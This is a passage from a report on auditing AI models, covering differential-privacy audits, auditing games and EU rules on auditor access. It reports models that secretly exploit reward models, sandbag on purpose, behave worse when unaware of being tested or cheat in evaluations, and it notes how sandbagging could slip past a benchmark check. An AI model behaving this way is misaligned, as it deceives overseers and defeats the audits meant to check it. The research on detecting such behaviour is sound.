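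In the experiments, both kinds of importance sampling gave better estimates than recombining activations, which did better than fitting a bell curve. The bell curve was barely better than always giving the same well-chosen estimate. Searching for individual tokens worked better on the smaller models, and the random walk on the larger ones. Wu and Hilton think that combinations of tokens matter more in larger models.

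These rankings depend on how the researchers scored the errors. If the true probability is p and the estimate is q, their penalty is

p/q − ln(p/q) − 1

An estimate ten times too low has a penalty of about 6.7, while one ten times too high has a penalty of about 1.4. An estimate of zero would have an infinite penalty, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens. An auditor could not do this, because she doesn't know any of the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) criticise the adjustment for this reason in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*. They propose a scoring rule that stays finite for an estimate of zero and lets the evaluator choose how much more to penalise underestimating a risk than overestimating it.

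Parulekar and Liu developed another way to estimate these probabilities from activations, which splits a rare event into a series of more common ones. For example, we might start with 1,000 activations, keep the 100 closest to producing the output, copy them until there are 1,000 again, and vary the copies slightly. If we have to repeat this eight times before the activations produce the output, the estimate is (1/10)^8, or one in 100 million. The variations should follow the distribution of activations that the model produces, but the method uses a fitted approximation, so the estimate will be poor if the approximation is poor for extreme activations.

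On problems like Wu and Hilton's, the new method did better than recombining activations for the one-layer and four-layer models when the scoring penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. The two methods nearly tied for the two-layer model. When the scoring heavily penalised underestimates, recombining could do better because it tends to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu suggest that a method with this tendency may be preferable for auditing catastrophic risks. But overestimating on small models doesn't guarantee an upper limit, and recombining could still underestimate the one probability that matters.

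Wu and Hilton still want to develop methods that don't search for triggers, even though importance sampling did better in their tests. Their example is a model that outputs the SHA-256 hash of its input, a scrambled string of 256 bits. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a particular hash, so importance sampling would give an estimate of zero. But we can treat the hash as random and estimate the probability of any particular output as one in 2^256. This estimate assumes that the function has no special pattern, which an auditor would have to justify for a trained model.

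They hope that such methods could eventually detect a model that behaves well in tests and badly in use. The auditor would choose a distribution that gives at least a small probability to every input the model might meet after release. Suppose every input is at least a millionth as likely in this distribution as in public use. If the model fails on one public request in 1,000, it must fail on at least one in a billion of the auditor's inputs. A reliable upper limit below one in a billion on the failure rate for the auditor's inputs would therefore rule out a failure rate that high in public use. None of the methods provides such a limit yet.

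The experiments are also far from this goal in other ways. The tokens in each input were independent, unlike words in a real conversation, and the output was a single token, which a developer could easily filter out. The failures that worry safety researchers usually involve long answers or a series of actions. Wu and Hilton suggest that researchers could define such failures formally by using another model to identify them, for instance by counting code as buggy if GPT-4 classifies it as buggy. The estimate would then measure how often GPT-4 classifies code as buggy, including when it is wrong.

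## Experiments that gave auditors different access

Theory can show that one auditor may be stronger than another, but not by how much on a particular trained model. Some researchers have measured the difference by auditing the same kind of system with different access. Privacy researchers have done this the longest, and the claim they audit is itself a limit on how well distinguishers can do.

### A guarantee against every distinguisher

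Suppose a hospital trains a model on patient records, and someone who sees the model wants to know whether Maria's record was among them. Her two sources are training with the record and training without it. Training involves random choices, so each source can produce many different models. The training method satisfies *differential privacy* with parameters ε and δ if, for every test, every data set and every record,

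Pr(test outputs 1 after training with the record) ≤ e^ε × Pr(test outputs 1 after training without it) + δ

and the same holds with the two sources swapped. δ is tiny, often one in 100,000, so we can mostly ignore it. This ε is not the tolerance in outcome indistinguishability. It limits the ratio of two probabilities, not their difference.

With an ε of 1, a test that reports Maria's record 1 percent of the time when it is absent can report it at most 2.7 percent of the time when it is present. With an ε of 8, that factor of 2.7 rises to almost 3,000, so a test with one false alarm in 10,000 might catch 30 percent of cases. The largest possible advantage is (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1), which is 0.05 for an ε of 0.1, 0.46 for 1 and 0.999 for 8. Developers often accept values near 8 because more privacy reduces accuracy. *Revisiting the Provable-Auditable Privacy Gap of DP-SGD* (Modi, Balaji and colleagues,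 2026) cites results on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. The best private models reached only 60 percent accuracy at an ε of about 1, and needed an ε of about 8 to get above 80 percent.

Differential privacy sets no limit on the distinguisher's computing power. The usual way to achieve it is DP-SGD (differentially private stochastic gradient descent), which caps each record's influence on each training step and adds random noise. The standard proof holds even if the distinguisher sees the model after every step. But *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Efficient, End-to-End, and Tight DP Auditing* (2025) notes that developers usually release only the final model, so researchers have asked whether a distinguisher who sees only that model learns much less than the proof allows.

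### Measuring ε by trying to detect one record

An audit can't confirm a claimed ε, because that would take every test, data set and record. It can show that the true ε is at least some value. The auditor makes up an unusual record called a *canary*, such as a blank image with a label. She trains many models with the canary and many without it, then measures each finished model's error on it. A small error suggests that the canary was in the training data. She picks a cut-off, counts how often it gives the wrong answer, and calculates

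ε ≥ ln((detection rate − δ) / false-alarm rate)

The auditor uses a lower confidence limit for the detection rate and an upper one for the false-alarm rate. If these are 60 percent and 1 percent, ε is at least ln 60, or about 4.1. A developer who claimed an ε of 3 has made a mistake in either the proof or the code.

The number of models the auditor trains limits the ε she can show. If she trains 1,000 models with the canary and 1,000 without it, and her test never errs, the false-alarm rate could still be 0.3 percent, so she can't show an ε above about 5.8. To show an ε of 8, she would need roughly 9,000 models without the canary.

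Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) showed in *Tight Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning* that, because DP-SGD adds normally distributed noise, an auditor who knows this can infer how a test would behave at very low error rates from its behaviour at ordinary ones. If a test makes both kinds of error 16 percent of the time, the formula above gives an ε of only 1.7, but two normal distributions that overlap this much correspond to an ε of about 10 when δ is one in 100,000. In one comparison, this method gave an accurate estimate from 1,000 observations, whereas that formula needed 100 million.

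The shortcut replaces data with an assumption about how the developer trained the model. Modi and colleagues warn that such extrapolation can inflate the result and is not always formally justified.

### The final model or every training step

Papers on privacy often call an auditor who sees every training step "white-box" and one who sees only the final model "black-box", although Modi and colleagues say the field uses both terms inconsistently. *Beyond Membership* (2025) distinguishes three kinds of auditor. The white-box auditor sees the intermediate models. The hidden-state auditor sees only the final model but may interfere during training. The black-box auditor may only add records before training starts and see how the final model responds to them.

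The levels of access in these experiments don't match the policy distinction between queries and weights. An auditor with the final model usually needs only its error on the canary, which she could calculate from a query that returns probabilities. An auditor who sees every training step has the training history, which white-box access in the policy sense doesn't include. Both also need to run the training themselves, often hundreds of times, so they are testing the training method more than any one finished model.

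Nasr and colleagues compared the two auditors on image classifiers with a claimed ε of 8. The auditor who saw every training step inserted a canary gradient, an artificial update to the weights, and checked whether each noisy update contained it. Every step gave her a new observation, so she needed only two training runs. On CIFAR-10, her lower bound on ε was about 7. The auditor who saw only the final model trained 1,000 models with a planted image and 1,000 without it. Her lower bound was about 1.6, too low to refute a claim that the same model had an ε of 2.

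The two auditors differed in what they could insert as well as what they saw. One controlled a gradient, while the other could only plant an image. This difference probably explains little of the gap, since an auditor who saw every step but planted images still got nearly tight bounds on the same type of network for ε below 10. A bigger problem is that DP-SGD uses a random batch of records at each step, which further hides any one record. In most of the experiments where the auditor saw every step, the canary was always in the batch, but in the audits of the final model it was there only when the random draw included it. Nasr and colleagues write that they could not easily separate this effect from the effect of access.

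The auditing method mattered about as much as the access. In a 2021 audit, the auditors saw every training step and inserted gradients, but their lower bound on ε for CIFAR-10 was below 1, against a claimed ε of 8. Two years later, Nasr and colleagues used the same access and better statistics to raise the bound to about 7.

Better methods also improved audits of the final model. In *Nearly Tight Black-Box Auditing of Differentially Private Machine Learning*, Annamalai and De Cristofaro (2024) first trained a model without privacy on similar data, then started the private training from the resulting weights. The model had already learned most of what was in ordinary records, so their gradients were small and the canary's stood out. An auditor may choose the starting weights least favourable to privacy because the privacy proof holds for any of them.

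With a claimed ε of 10, the audits' average lower bound was 6.48 on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and 4.96 on CIFAR-10. With ordinary starting weights, it was 3.41 and 0.69. Each average came from five audits that used only 200 models each. Training used all the records at every step, so the results don't show what an auditor would find when training uses random batches.

Access to the final model can look weak because nobody has yet found a good test for it. *It's Our Loss* (2024) constructs a loss function, the measure of error that training minimises, for which the standard bound on ε can't be improved even if the developer releases only the final model. Hiding the intermediate steps therefore gives no extra protection for that loss function. This is a worst case, and the result doesn't show how much hiding the steps helps for the loss functions that developers normally use.

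### Audits that overstated the leak

Many of these audits also contain a statistical error. An auditor has to choose a cut-off for deciding whether a model saw the canary. Several teams tried many cut-offs, calculated a 95 percent lower bound for each, and reported the largest. Each bound has at most a 5 percent chance of exceeding the true ε, but the largest of them is more likely to do so. Similarly, an auditor who checks 20 requirements and raises an alarm if any one fails is more likely to raise a false alarm than one who checks a single requirement.

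In *Reliable Estimation of Differential Privacy under Selection Bias*, Dorseuil, Annamalai and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in simulations where they knew the true privacy level. They ran 10,000 audits for each setting. The usual procedure overstated the leak in up to 19.4 percent of audits, almost four times the stated error rate. An auditor using it could wrongly accuse a compliant developer of breaking a privacy promise.

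Annamalai and De Cristofaro retrained only the last layer of a large network and ran five audits at each of four claimed values of ε. At three of these values, the highest of the five lower bounds exceeded the claimed ε. At least three of the 20 bounds were therefore too high, whereas a 5 percent error rate would produce one on average. They attributed the excess to random variation.

One correction is to choose the cut-off on some of the models and calculate the bound on the others. A more efficient version splits the models into five parts, uses each part in turn to choose a cut-off, and adjusts the confidence level for the five choices. Dorseuil and colleagues repeated several earlier audits and calculated both the original bounds and valid ones. The table gives five results for a claimed ε of 4.

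| What the auditor sees | What she controls | Model and data | Original method | Best valid method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final model | One training record | Small network, photos of clothing | 0.69 | 0.88 |
| Final model | One training record and the starting weights | Last layer of a large network, CIFAR-10 | 3.47 | 2.74 |
| Starting and final model | A gradient at every step | Housing data | 3.31 | 3.01 |
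| Every step | A gradient at every step | Image network, CIFAR-10 | 3.11 | 1.84 |
| Every step of a single run | 5,000 canaries | Larger image network, CIFAR-10 | 2.69 | 2.13 |

The first audit already used a valid method, which the researchers improved. Its confidence level is 99 percent, while the others have 95 percent. The second and third auditors have higher valid bounds than either auditor who sees every step. The audits use different data, models and numbers of training runs, so this doesn't show that seeing less helps. But it does undermine the impression from 2023 that an auditor with only the final model must find far less. What the auditor controls during training seems to matter a great deal.

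The correction matters most when the claimed ε is small. In the fourth row, where the audit covered every step, the bound at a claimed ε of 1 fell from 0.54 to 0.04, so the original audit had established almost nothing at that level.

The last row comes from an audit that takes less computation because it trains only one model. The auditor tosses a coin for each of 5,000 canaries to decide whether to include it, trains the model, and then guesses which canaries were included. If ε is 1 and δ is zero, she can expect to be right on at most 73 percent of her guesses. She can abstain when she is unsure, and the analysis accounts for all her guesses concerning the same model. This audit still requires control over the training data before training starts. Dorseuil and colleagues also mention newer methods that need no extra training. One compares records that the model trained on with similar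 records that it did not. An outsider could use such a method on a finished model only if she knew which records were in the training data, and that information comes from the developer's documents.

### Tests that a defence can blind

Modi and colleagues changed the training method so that audits of the final model found much less privacy leakage. During training, their filter scores each record by the size of its gradient and regularly discards the highest-scoring records in each class. On the image data sets, it discards 5 images per class in each pass through the data, up to 10 percent in total. They prove that the filter leaves the guaranteed ε unchanged.

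Each audit used 200 models trained with a canary and 200 trained without one. At a claimed ε of 10, a canary designed to stand out from the training data gave lower bounds on ε of 2.93 on CIFAR-10 and 3.46 on MNIST without the filter. With the filter, both bounds were 0, and accuracy on new images fell by less than one percentage point. The filter also reduced the bounds from other canaries, though not always to 0. One kind of mislabelled digit still gave 0.69.

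The guaranteed ε was 10 both with and without the filter, so an audit result of 0 could mean either that the filtered models leak less or that the available tests miss what they leak. Modi and colleagues say they can't tell which from their experiments. The filter discards unusual records such as canaries, so the audit might be a poor measure of what the models leak about an ordinary patient. They checked for this and found that the filter did not expose any other record to a comparable degree. They also tried to design a canary that would evade the filter, but in every version they tried, the filter discarded it within about the first 17 of 100 passes through the data, on average.

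Modi and colleagues also tested HAMP, a defence that works partly by hiding information from anyone who queries the model. It returns the correct ranking of the possible labels but replaces the model's real probabilities with ones from its answers to random noise. An auditor who relies on those probabilities would learn little. Another team had already shown how to get around this with a test that ignores the probabilities. It queries the model with 18 mirrored or shifted versions of an image and records only whether each label is right. Modi and colleagues repeated this test on HAMP with 64 models and 500 mislabelled canaries. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, it detected 28.5 percent of the canaries that the model had trained on. The same kind of test detected 0.95 percent against Modi and colleagues' own filter.

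An auditor who saw less informative outputs did well because she used a better test, so a developer who hides a model's probabilities has not necessarily made the model leak less.

### Finding mistakes in privacy code

A privacy audit can also reveal that a developer's code doesn't do what the proof assumes. Nasr and colleagues planted three bugs in training code with a claimed ε of 1.27 for a single step, and compared their method with older ones. With every method, the auditor could observe the training step.

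- **Clipping too late.** The code capped the influence of the whole batch instead of capping each record separately. Every method found a violation, but the older ones gave bounds below 10, which might suggest that some privacy remained. The new method gave a bound above 35.
- **Repeated noise.** The code could choose from only 100 possible noise patterns. The new method and one of the older ones noticed. Nasr and colleagues mention that a similar mistake once appeared in the official example of DP-SGD for JAX, a widely used software library.
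- **Too little noise.** The new method found the violation when the true ε was 1.57. The older ones still missed it at 2.17.

These experiments held the auditor's access fixed and varied the statistics, which changed how well the auditor did. Nasr and colleagues acknowledge that an auditor who checks individual steps would probably miss a mistake in how the code chooses each batch of records.

The final model can be enough to detect gross errors. Nasr and colleagues trained models with the cap on each record's influence but no noise, which gives no differential privacy. They compared 1,000 final models trained with a canary to 1,000 trained without it and got lower bounds between 23.4 and 41.0, depending on the cap. The highest value their method could return from that many models was 44.0.

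### Hidden objectives in language models

In a privacy audit, unlike in an audit of a chatbot, the auditor knows exactly what to look for and can compare her result with a proven upper bound. In an *auditing game*, one team gives a model a hidden fault and another team tries to find it without knowing what it is.

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) ran an auditing game in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. Their model had learned to exploit flaws in reward models, the programs that score a language model's answers during training. It gave answers it predicted those programs would rate highly, even when users would not want them. Four teams had up to three days to find out what was wrong with it. Three had the model's weights and training data, and all three identified the hidden objective. The fourth could only query the model through an API, and failed.

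The successful teams searched the training data, tried prompts designed to provoke revealing behaviour, and used *sparse autoencoders*. These tools break a model's activations into many features, which researchers can try to label with meanings such as "flattery" or "computer code".

The result fits the view of Casper and colleagues that auditors need more than queries, but one game with four teams is weak evidence for it. If access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the team with the API would still have had a one-in-four chance of being the one that failed. The teams also consisted of different people. And because the team with the API lacked both the weights and the training data, while the others had both (white-box and outside-the-box access, in Casper and colleagues' terms), we can't tell from the game which of the two would have helped it. To learn whether to ask for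 weights or for data, a regulator would need a game with at least two more kinds of team, one with only the weights and one with queries and the data.

*AuditBench* (2026) uses an AI agent to audit 56 language models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours, such as excessive deference to users, opposition to AI regulation or secret loyalty to a country. The agent talks with a model over many turns, uses whatever tools the researchers give it, and then has to identify the hidden behaviour. Because the same agent can investigate the same models with different tools, any improvement is easier to attribute to a tool than it is with teams of people.

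The benchmark averages about four models per behaviour. If models with the same behaviour are similar to investigate, the 56 results are closer to 14 independent ones. An agent that does well with a tool on these behaviours might still do badly on a kind of fault the benchmark doesn't include.

The researchers describe a *tool-to-agent gap*, in which a tool produces an accurate hypothesis about what is wrong with a model but the agent fails to use it effectively. For example, a tool that reads a model's activations might list 30 topics, one of which is "regulation". Someone who already knows that regulation is the answer would call the tool a success, but an investigator who doesn't know might follow up five of the other topics and report something slightly odd about one of them. So a tool that succeeds when tested on its own may not help auditors find more faults. Likewise, access to a model's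 weights helps an auditor only if she has tools that extract something from them and can tell which of the results to pursue.

*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, the deliberate underperformance that METR could not rule out for o3. The study used one team of auditors and five specially prepared models, some of which underperformed under certain conditions. Five models are too few to estimate a detection rate. If a team correctly classified four of five models as honest or underperforming, its true success rate could be anywhere from about 28 to 99 percent, and someone tossing a coin would do at least as well about 19 percent of the time. Even a perfect score would be compatible with a true rate of 55 percent. With only one team, the study also can't separate the effect of the auditors' tools from that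 of their experience.

### White-box findings about released models

A white-box finding is harder to check when a developer examines a real model before release, because nobody knows the answer as the organisers of an auditing game do. The most useful cases are those where the developer changed something inside the model and its behaviour also changed.

Anthropic's September 2025 system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (a safety report published with the model) describes behavioural tests in which the model sometimes wrote that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic's researchers looked for internal representations connected with this suspicion and suppressed them. The model then misbehaved more often in some tests.

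An auditor with only query access could have read the model's remarks about being tested and worried that its suspicion was affecting the results, but she couldn't have removed the suspicion to see what changed. Her position is close to that of an auditor whose queries a system recognises. An auditor with the weights can intervene, but suppressing a representation may also disturb other parts of the model, so we can't assume that all the additional misbehaviour is what the model would do if it believed the situation was real. The intervention also doesn't show how the model behaves with the public, who use the version with nothing suppressed.

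If the researchers had found no representation of suspicion, the result would have been as ambiguous as a classifier's failure to detect a user's politics. To interpret it, they would have needed to test the tool on models they knew were suspicious and report how often it detected the suspicion. Auditing games can supply such models.

### Planted faults and unknown ones

All these experiments measure how well auditors detect faults that someone planted. Nobody can calculate directly how many unknown faults an audit missed.

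Software engineers sometimes estimate that number by planting bugs in a program before a review. Suppose an auditor finds nine of ten planted bugs and 18 others. If the others are as easy to find as the planted ones, she has found about 90 percent of them, so there are about 20 in total and about two still hidden. If they are only half as easy to find, she has found about 45 percent, so there are about 40 in total and about 22 still hidden. The estimate depends heavily on how easy the other bugs are to find compared with the planted ones, which the experiment doesn't measure.

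That assumption may not hold for language models. Researchers plant faults that they can describe in a sentence, so that they can judge whether an auditor's answer is right. An accidental fault may be spread over many situations and have no simple description. On the other hand, a team that plants a fault may try hard to hide it, whereas many accidental faults, such as GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating in METR's tests, are easy to see. Planted faults might therefore be harder or easier to find than accidental ones.

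Participants in an auditing game also know there is probably something to find, so they will keep looking after a day without results, when an auditor of a commercial product might reasonably stop. A better experiment would include some models with no planted fault and count how often auditors report one anyway. Without those models, a team that always reports a fault would have a perfect detection rate, even though its advantage in telling faulty models from sound ones is zero.

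Access also includes working time. A team that already has suitable tools can do more in three days with one model than a team that has to build them. The outside evaluators who had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5 also had to look for any dangerous behaviour, not one planted objective. To find out what the weights add, an experiment would have to give several teams of similar skill the same time and tools, and vary only whether they receive the weights. The privacy audits come closest to this because a researcher can run the same statistical test with different access, but differences in the canary, the starting weights and the random batches have made it difficult to isolate the effect of access.

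## What laws and agreements grant auditors, and how secrecy is handled

In an experiment, the researcher decides what each auditor may see, but in practice this depends on a law, a contract or a company's promise. These rules range from a questionnaire that the system's owner fills in to a right to demand the model's weights. Each rule implies a claim that the audit should support, but some rules grant too little access to support it.

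### Questionnaires and past decisions

Cen and Alur surveyed laws that require audits of automated systems. As they describe it, Canada's directive on automated decisions requires a federal agency to answer 51 questions about a system's risks and 34 about how the agency reduces them. The answers show what the agency believes about its system but don't establish how the system behaves. California's privacy law requires risk assessments from businesses whose use of personal data poses a significant risk, but the assessments need not reveal trade secrets.

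New York City's Local Law 144 requires an independent auditor to check a hiring tool for bias before its first use and then every year, and it requires a public summary. The city can fine violators up to $1,500 per instance. Because the rules normally call for historical data, the auditor usually works from records without querying the tool.

Records are enough for a claim about selection rates. Suppose they show that a tool selected 120 of 400 women and 200 of 500 men. The rates are 30 and 40 percent, so the women's rate is 0.75 times the men's, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.90. This supports a claim about applicants like those in the records, provided the employer didn't choose which records to hand over. The ratio doesn't show whether the tool would score the same CV differently under a man's name, which the auditor could test only by submitting both versions.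 For the audit before first use, the employer has no records of its own yet, so the auditor needs data from elsewhere.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires yearly independent audits of the largest online platforms and search engines, and bars them from keeping the same auditor for more than ten years in a row. Cen and Alur note that the act also gives researchers special access to data and systems so that they can check for problems regulators haven't thought of. Most audit rules instead specify in advance which faults to look for.

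### High-risk systems in the EU

The EU's AI Act places its heaviest duties on systems it classes as high-risk, which include some used by police, border guards and banks. National market surveillance authorities check these systems once they are on the market. Under *Article 74*, in the European Commission's text as amended in July 2026, an authority gets full access to the documentation and to the data sets for training, validation and testing, as far as its task requires. It can demand the source code only if two conditions hold:

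- The authority needs the code to judge whether the system meets the Act's requirements for high-risk systems.
- The authority has exhausted tests and checks based on the provider's data and documentation, or those checks have proved insufficient.

The second condition is hardest to meet where the code would help most. Suppose a tool contains a hidden rule that rejects everyone who once worked for a particular employer. The authority's tests will probably miss the rule, and tests that find no problem won't seem insufficient. The authority could instead argue in its request, before running any tests, that tests alone can't establish some claims, such as that no applicant ever gets a risk score above 0.9. A provider might dispute that this meets the condition.

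Article 74 also doesn't mention weights, so an authority that receives the source code might still be unable to run the trained model. The rules for notified bodies, the organisations that certify some systems before sale, are clearer. In the European Commission's text of April 2026, which predates the summer's amendments, *Annex VII* lets a notified body see the trained model and its parameters after all other reasonable means have failed. The body can also run its own tests if the provider's don't satisfy it, and visit the premises where the provider develops the system. But many systems don't go through a notified body. Cen and Alur note that providers may do the assessment themselves, depending on whether harmonised standards exist.

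This order of access suits some requirements. Without seeing the weights, an authority with the data sets can check whether the training data meet the Act's standards. If a notified body finds that the data fall short, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

Authorities will have little use for these powers until the duties for high-risk systems apply. The amendments postponed those duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

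### General-purpose models

The rules for general-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have applied since 2 August 2025. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) gives 2 August 2026 as the start of enforcement, including requests for access to models.

*Article 92*, in the European Commission's text, lets the Commission's AI Office evaluate a model to check whether the provider complies with the Act, but only if the information it has already requested is insufficient. The office may also evaluate a model to investigate systemic risks, meaning large-scale risks from the most capable models, and the text sets no such condition for this. In either case, the Commission can ask for access through an API or "further appropriate technical means and tools, including source code".

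The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out what access may include. It is the final version of the draft on which the Future of Life Institute and the industry associations disagreed, and it took effect on 10 August 2026. As in the draft, access may extend to the weights, the hosting infrastructure and everything the provider's employees can reach. The regulation also lists the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it runs, so an evaluator could run the kind of test in which Anthropic suppressed Claude Sonnet 4.5's representation of being tested.

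The regulation requires access to be appropriate to the evaluation's objectives, which addresses at least part of BSA's complaint about the draft. It doesn't adopt the fixed order that CCIA Europe wanted, which started with documents. The Commission also kept its power to make providers switch off logs that could track its access, but only as far as needed to protect the evaluation's integrity and confidentiality.

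The access is broad enough to test almost any claim about how a model behaves. The Commission needs enough staff and computing power to use it, because an auditor gains little from weights it can't study. The Commission may appoint independent experts, but it must consider whether they share owners, managers or staff with a provider, and whether they have had contracts with any provider in at least the previous 12 months. Most organisations that know how to test frontier models have worked with their developers, so the Commission may have to choose between experience and independence.

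Auditors may not be able to tell from a model's finished weights whether its developer penalised it during training for revealing bad intentions in its chain of thought. Checking claims about a model's history therefore requires a different power from access to the model. For this reason, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* treats the AI Office's right to demand information under Article 91 as the foundation of enforcement. Providers face fines for incomplete or misleading answers, but the Office still needs some way to detect them.

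### What the Code of Practice promises outside evaluators

Developers can follow a voluntary code to show that they comply with the Act. The European Commission's page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories, while xAI has signed only the chapter on safety and security, which applies to the few most advanced models.

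The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) commits signatories to giving evaluation teams adequate access to the model. Where appropriate, this includes activations, gradients, the raw scores behind each token, the chain of thought and a version of the model with the fewest safeguards. The teams should also receive relevant training data, past results and enough time. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most evaluations, while the outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had less than a week.

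Both the developer's own teams and independent outsiders must carry out evaluations, and the developer may not store or analyse the outsiders' test inputs and outputs without permission. Under one of two exceptions to the requirement for outside evaluators, a developer may go ahead without one if it searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and still finds nobody qualified. It must then account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable.

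The other exception covers a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier model whose risks the developer has already assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one on a set of lightweight benchmarks. This is a test by queries, and a model that underperforms on purpose could easily pass it. The Code asks developers to reduce this risk with techniques such as fine-tuning, which a developer can apply because it has the weights. But the exception removes the requirement for outside evaluators, who might have checked whether the developer did so. The claim that a model has no dangerous ability beyond its predecessor's would be better supported if an outsider first confirmed that the low scores reflected the model's real ability.

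The Code offers evaluators access to activations and gradients "as appropriate" but leaves the meaning of that phrase open, so a developer could decide that a given evaluation needs neither.

### Promises of embedded evaluators

Anthropic's 2026 *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes that every frontier developer engage at least one qualified independent evaluator to publish a review of the developer's evaluations and risk reports. Anthropic says that requiring regular risk reports and independent evaluators would go beyond California and New York law. On evaluators' access, Anthropic asks only that governments and industry ensure it is "sufficient".

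In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a more definite promise to give outside evaluators permanent access to the company. *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the access would cover its safety practices. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, the evaluators would have the same access as an employee. They could check whether the company follows its safety practices, report incidents, and examine a model's alignment during training (roughly, whether it pursues the aims its developers intended). Prothom Alo's *Anthropic CEO urges AI companies to slow model development* adds that they would see internal risk-assessment processes and the relevant tools. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same.

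A permanent evaluator can support claims that a one-off audit can't. She is there when the model changes, so she can keep her findings current. She can watch a training run instead of reconstructing it from documents, and she can see which internal tests the developer ran, not just the ones it reported. Most of these claims are about the company's conduct, which an auditor can't establish by querying the model.

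What "employee-level access" includes depends on the employee. A salesperson may never see a log, and under the Code, developers are supposed to limit how many staff have direct access to the weights. The evaluator's freedom to publish matters as much as what she sees. OpenAI could have blocked some of METR's conclusions about GPT-5.6 Sol, and a company could likewise block conclusions from an embedded evaluator who needed its approval to publish. Her contract with the company might also make her less useful to the Commission, which has to consider it before appointing her as an independent expert.

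The White House accord of 29 September 2026 also relies on promises. It covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, the Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026). A company could appoint an external auditor and show her only documents, so the public can't tell from the appointment alone which claims she could check.

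Amodei returned to the subject in November in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), where he writes that whether people lose control of a model depends partly on how well they can look inside it. This is an argument for giving auditors more than query access. He also proposes principles for legislation. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi reports that Amodei presents the legislation's five main elements as a minimum and opposes broad federal pre-emption, in which a national law would override state laws. Thezvi considers even the most responsible practices at Anthropic badly inadequate.

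### Grades of access

A developer and an evaluator who agree on "appropriate" access may mean different things by the word. Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to make such agreements clearer, and believe that each level corresponds to one of the standards the Code uses to define "appropriate". The table shows how the information grows with the level, with internal tests as the example.

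| Level | Access to the model | Information about the developer's internal tests | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Queries, which can include the raw chain of thought and a version without safety training | Brief statements, such as whether internal results conflict with the evaluator's | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also probabilities, some activations, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's data | Methods, sample sizes and confidence intervals | State of the art |
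| AL3 | Also gradients, all activations, and fine-tuning towards any goal the evaluator specifies | Full reports and transcripts | More innovative processes |

OpenAI has already given an assurance of the first kind, telling METR that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's internal results. A yes-or-no statement like this can be useful, but an evaluator can't check it without seeing the results.

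Higher levels burden the developer more, so Charnock and colleagues match them to the stakes of a release. That works less well for checking a particular claim, because the levels raise access to the model and information about it together. An auditor checking whether a developer trained against the chain of thought needs the most detailed information but no gradients, while one checking whether an API serves the model it names may need only a reference copy and some queries. Another standard they describe, AEF-1, starts from the claim and calls for enough technical access to assess the specific characteristics under evaluation. That is closer to how an auditor would choose access, but two parties can disagree about how much is enough.

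The levels also depend on someone deciding how large a change is. If average scores barely moved, a developer might call an update minor and offer only AL1, even though the new version has a rare trigger that the old one lacked. Queries can support a claim about average scores, but probably not the claim that nothing dangerous has changed.

### What could leak

Developers object that an auditor with deep access might leak what she learns or use it herself. Charnock and colleagues think leaks by evaluators are unlikely but describe several ways they could happen. An evaluator might reconstruct part of the model from its activations and gradients, or work out its size from log probabilities. She might learn how to bypass the safety filters, then store her notes carelessly. A malicious evaluator could plan a cyberattack using a version of the model without refusals. Evaluators who work for several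 companies might unintentionally carry know-how from one to another. Safeguards against these risks also take up the time of staff who may have no experience with them.

The usual legal safeguard is a duty of confidentiality. Experts who act for the Commission must protect business secrets and maintain security protocols, and the Commission can dismiss them if they don't. Under *qualified transparency*, an oversight body bound by such a duty sees the relevant information, but the public doesn't. *High-risk AI transparency?* (2025) examines how the AI Act uses this approach. The public can't repeat the auditor's tests and has to trust the findings.

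Charnock and colleagues also list practical safeguards from other industries, such as accounts that expire, document rooms on the company's premises, escorts and staff screening. The investigators of the attack on Hugging Face worked roughly this way at OpenAI's offices.

One of these safeguards, a record of every file an evaluator opens and every command she runs, conflicts with the integrity of the audit. It would help a company trace a leak, but it would also show the company how she tests. The industry associations had the same disagreement with the Commission over logs. A third party could keep the record and open it only if someone suspected a leak. The company would then have less reason to watch the tests, and the evaluator would still be accountable for what she took.

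### Tests on weights that stay with the developer

Most white-box tests don't require the auditor to have a copy of the weights. Casper and colleagues use the term *de facto white-box access* for an arrangement in which she can run any process on the system but can't copy its parameters. She can compute gradients, examine activations and fine-tune the model, all on the developer's servers. In their table of techniques, she can do everything that a white-box auditor can, apart from copying the parameters.

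Limiting how much data can leave the servers makes it slow to copy a whole model. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up two terabytes. If the interface releases at most 100 megabytes a day, an auditor would need about 55 years to copy it. The limit gives much less protection to the ideas in the model. The auditor could copy a single layer of 250 million parameters, which takes up 500 megabytes, in five days, and a description of a clever training method might fit on one page.

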